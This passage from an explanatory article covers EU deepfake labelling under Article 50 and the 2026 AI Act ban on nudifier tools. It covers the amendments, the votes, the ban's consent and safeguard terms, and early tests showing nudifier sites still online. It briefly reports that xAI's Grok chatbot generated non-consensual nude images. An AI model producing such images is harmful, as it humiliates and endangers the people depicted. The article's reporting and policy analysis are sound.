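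The best argument for broad labelling is that patchy labelling can mislead people too. Once viewers get used to AI labels, they may take a missing label as a sign that a video is real. Several studies reviewed by Rijsbosch and colleagues found that labels can make people more likely to believe misleading AI content that is unlabelled. Other research in their review suggests that labels help people recognise AI content and that users want all of it labelled. Labels could also let people or platforms filter out AI content, which works better when more of it is labelled.

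The broadcasters object to how many kinds of content need a label, while the danger of false reassurance depends on how many deepfakes actually get one. A sensible policy would require labels for a fairly narrow category of content and make sure nearly everything in it is labelled. Article 50 partly does this by covering realistic deepfakes and leaving out text that an editor has reviewed. But the Commission's broad reading of "existing" persons and events widens the category, so a photorealistic reconstruction in a news programme could need a label even if it shows nobody real.

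Labels have limited effect even when everyone notices them. Some of the reviewed research found that deepfakes continue to influence people who have been warned about them. Creators also have a reason to avoid labels. Labelled posts can attract less engagement, and the ranking systems that Geese criticises reward engagement, so a creator who labels a post may reach fewer people.

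## Why did the Greens/EFA seek a ban on some deepfake tools in 2026?

A sexual deepfake can harm the person it shows even if every viewer knows it is fake. The Irish MEP Michael McNamara said in Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* that victims can face humiliation, bullying and threats, and that the image may stay online for good. In a press release from Greens/EFA (2026), Kim van Sparrentak also cited blackmail and severe damage to mental health. A label might help a victim convince others that the picture is fake, but she never agreed to appear in it, and her classmates or colleagues have still seen it.

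The Greens/EFA group wanted to ban nudifiers, AI tools that turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a nude or sexual image. Its campaign page, *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*, calls undressing women this way sexual abuse and criticises tech companies for making money from it.

There is also a practical case for acting against the tools, because removing images afterwards works badly. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) write in *Targeted and Ignored* that EU rules mostly leave victims to find and report the images themselves, and that the strictest duties fall on the largest platforms although most of the material is on small sites. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of Parliament and counted 50 members, including 46 women, as "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. They found live manipulated images of eight members, all women, while 22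 members appeared on pages that put a nudifier link beside their biography or portrait. The category is loose, since many of the other results were search records that may never have led to an image.

### How the ban got into the AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus on 19 November 2025, mainly to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act. The proposal did not include a ban on nudifiers, and the Greens/EFA regarded the whole proposal as deregulation. But it reopened the Act, so members could try to add to the list of prohibited practices in Article 5.

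Nude images made without people's consent gave the Greens/EFA a reason to seek a ban. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced such images and caused global outrage in early 2026, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). Parliament debated the subject that January.

By 14 February, members had tabled at least nine amendments banning some kind of deepfake or sexual-image tool. The European Parliament's *Amendementen 171* (2026), the Dutch version of the committee amendments, shows how much they differed:

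| Amendment | Tabled by | What it would have banned |
|---|---|---|
| 171 | Adnan Dibrani, Evin Incir and Christel Schaldemose (Social Democrats) | Systems that make deepfakes of real people without consent, sexual or not, except in evidently creative or satirical works |
| 172 | Assita Kanko (European Conservatives and Reformists) | Supplying systems that make it possible to show someone's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent |
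| 173 | Brando Benifei and 12 other Social Democrats | Systems that show people nude or in sexual acts without consent, or that substantially facilitate sexual abuse |
| 174 | The Left | Supplying or using systems with the intention of making sexualised content without consent, where this facilitates sharing and is likely to cause serious harm |
| 175 | Greens/EFA | Systems that can make sexualised or intimate content of people and can facilitate sharing it without consent |
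| 176 and 181 | McNamara and other Renew members | Systems that undress people, or show their intimate parts or sexual acts, without consent |
| 177 | Kateřina Konečná (no group) | Any system or feature that makes undressed or sexualised content of people possible |
| 179 | Regina Doherty (European People's Party) | Using AI to make child sexual abuse material |

Three Social Democrats, not the Greens/EFA, proposed the widest consent rule, amendment 171. The three compared using someone's face or voice in a deepfake without permission to identity theft.

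### What the Greens/EFA wanted beyond consent

Van Sparrentak and Markéta Gregorová tabled amendment 175 on behalf of the group, so it was formally the group's position, unlike the 2022 amendments. In February, MLex's *EU lawmakers divided on how to curb sexual deepfakes* reported that some centrist and left-wing members backed a ban limited to non-consensual content, and distinguished the Greens' position from theirs.

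The amendment would have banned systems based on what they could do, and it mentioned consent only in connection with sharing their output. A company could not have defended its nudifier by saying that users had promised to get permission, and an authority would not have had to show that anyone had made a particular image without consent.

However, the amendment, read literally, could have covered almost any image generator able to produce a nude, including one that an adult performer uses to make pictures of herself. It had no explicit exception for systems with safeguards, although a provider could have argued that a well-filtered system "cannot" make such images. In Greens/EFA's *AI trilogue* (2026), Gregorová said she did not see "a single legitimate use case" for nudifiers. That is plausible for a website built to undress strangers, but much less plausible for every system the amendment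 might have covered.

### From committee to law

Parliament chose the narrower approach. On 11 March the rapporteurs, McNamara and the Swedish European People's Party member Arba Kokalari, proposed a compromise banning systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, but exempting systems with effective safety measures. The two lead committees approved Parliament's position, including this ban, on 18 March. The full Parliament adopted it on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

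The trilogue deal reached on 7 May added a ban on systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Parliament gave its final approval on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026).

The fall in support is weak evidence of how members viewed the nudifier ban, because they were voting on the whole package. The European Conservatives and Reformists abstained because they wanted more simplification, according to Agence Europe's Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Greens/EFA and The Left objected to reopening the Act at all, saying the EU had "yielded to blackmail", but both welcomed the ban. Van Sparrentak called the outcome "a Green win" in Greens/EFA's *Nudifier ban* (2026).

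### What the law bans

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without consent. The operative text, quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), requires consent to be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit" and to cover that particular generation or manipulation, so posing for the original photograph is not enough.

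A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to make such material.
- The system was built for something else, but such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

The exception for effective safeguards therefore mainly helps general image generators and chatbots. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. A tool built to make intimate images must instead have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent of the person shown.

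Deployers break the ban only if they use a system in order to make prohibited material, not if it produces such material by accident. Private individuals are not deployers, so if a pupil uses a nudifier site to turn a classmate's photograph into a fake nude, the ban applies to the company behind the site and not to the pupil, who may still be committing a crime under other laws.

The ban also leaves out cartoonish or physically impossible bodies, minor edits to an existing intimate picture, and realistic images that reveal no intimate parts. Kammer (2026) noted in *EU-Parlament beschließt Verbot von KI für sexualisierte Deepfakes* that this last exclusion may still allow fake images of a real woman in a bikini, made without her consent. This is a serious gap, since such a picture can humiliate someone in much the same way as a nude.

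Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms, as under Article 50, the maximum is the lower of the two, which may be a small sum for a small nudifier company.

### Whose ban is it?

Greens/EFA's *AI ‘nudifier ban’ will protect women and children in EU* (2026) credits the ban to a Greens/EFA amendment and quotes van Sparrentak as saying that the group "had to push hard against Conservatives". McNamara gave a different account in December, saying he had made sure the issue entered the Omnibus.

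The ban in the European Parliament's *Report on the proposal for a regulation* (2026) seems to draw on McNamara's amendment 176 rather than the Greens/EFA text. It follows his wording closely, down to the sequence of altering, manipulating or artificially producing images or videos, and lacks what was distinctive about the Greens/EFA version. The Council may also have been a source, because the rapporteurs added the ban "following the example of the Council", according to Agence Europe's Stieffatre in *MEPs finalise their negotiations on report revising AI Act*.

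The final law moved slightly towards the group's position. It covers audio, which Parliament's March position did not, and its test for systems built for other purposes depends partly on their capabilities. But The Left, Konečná, and Benifei's group of Social Democrats had also asked for audio to be covered.

None of this shows who first raised the idea in the closed negotiations, where the Greens/EFA may well have pushed for it earliest or hardest. Some conservatives may also have resisted it there, even though Kanko tabled a ban of her own. But because amendments came from so many sides, the group looks like one of several contributors to the text, not its main author.

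### Comparison with the group's 2022 proposal

Article 52a, the consent rule that the group proposed in 2022, was much closer to the Social Democrats' amendment 171 than to the group's own amendment 175. The group's press releases on the nudifier ban do not mention Article 52a, and there is no good evidence that it led to the ban.

The ban adopted in 2026 is narrower than Article 52a because it covers only sexual and intimate material, but it is stricter within that area. It has no general exception for satire or art, only for depictions that are not realistic, whereas Article 52a's exception for free expression might have protected a realistic nude of a politician. The ban also applies to the company supplying the tool, while Article 52a concerned the use of AI systems to make deepfakes.

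### The delay to marking

The Omnibus also gave providers of older generative systems more time after 2 August 2026 to comply with the marking duty. The Commission proposed six months, until 2 February 2027, while Parliament wanted three, until 2 November 2026. The adopted deadline was 2 December 2026, the day the nudifier ban took effect.

The Greens/EFA did not mention marking in their press releases on the votes or the deal. They objected to reopening the Act and said after the trilogue that they had fought for "fast implementation", so they presumably preferred a short delay or none. It is unclear whether they were responsible for shortening this delay.

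### Enforcement since 2 December

On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites were still accessible in Germany and Italy, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026). The ten sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that the tenth site, which operates under Estonian law, appeared to be offline, and that Green members commissioned the research.

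The researchers tested all ten sites with a photorealistic image of a person who does not exist. No site rejected the image because of its content, and eight began undressing the person without payment. The Austrian Greens report in *Schilling/Grüne* (2026) that nine sites mention consent only in their terms of use, usually with a box to tick. Ticking a box does not seem a reliable way to show that someone else has consented.

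The test does not prove a breach, though, because the ban protects identifiable people and the test image did not show a real person. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators will need either full access to how the sites process uploads or a legally protected way to test them with photographs donated by real people.

The Commission has sent formal requests for information to Apple, Google and Meta about how they prevent the spread of nudifiers. The ban binds providers and deployers, so any action against these companies for hosting or advertising other firms' nudifiers would probably fall under the DSA. Van Sparrentak and Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green previously targeted by deepfakes, had already organised a letter from 81 members calling for such action. It urged the Commission to investigate without waiting for complaints and to extend its DSA proceedings against Meta to advertisements for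 nudifiers, according to Die Grünen's *Schilling/van Sparrentak/Grüne* (2026).

The Commission's AI Office now also oversees AI systems embedded in very large platforms, so it should be responsible for Grok. National authorities generally oversee small sites that run on someone else's model. At least two of the ten sites send photographs to a model they label as Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba releases for anyone to run. In late November, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not named an authority to enforce the ban, more than a year after the deadline.
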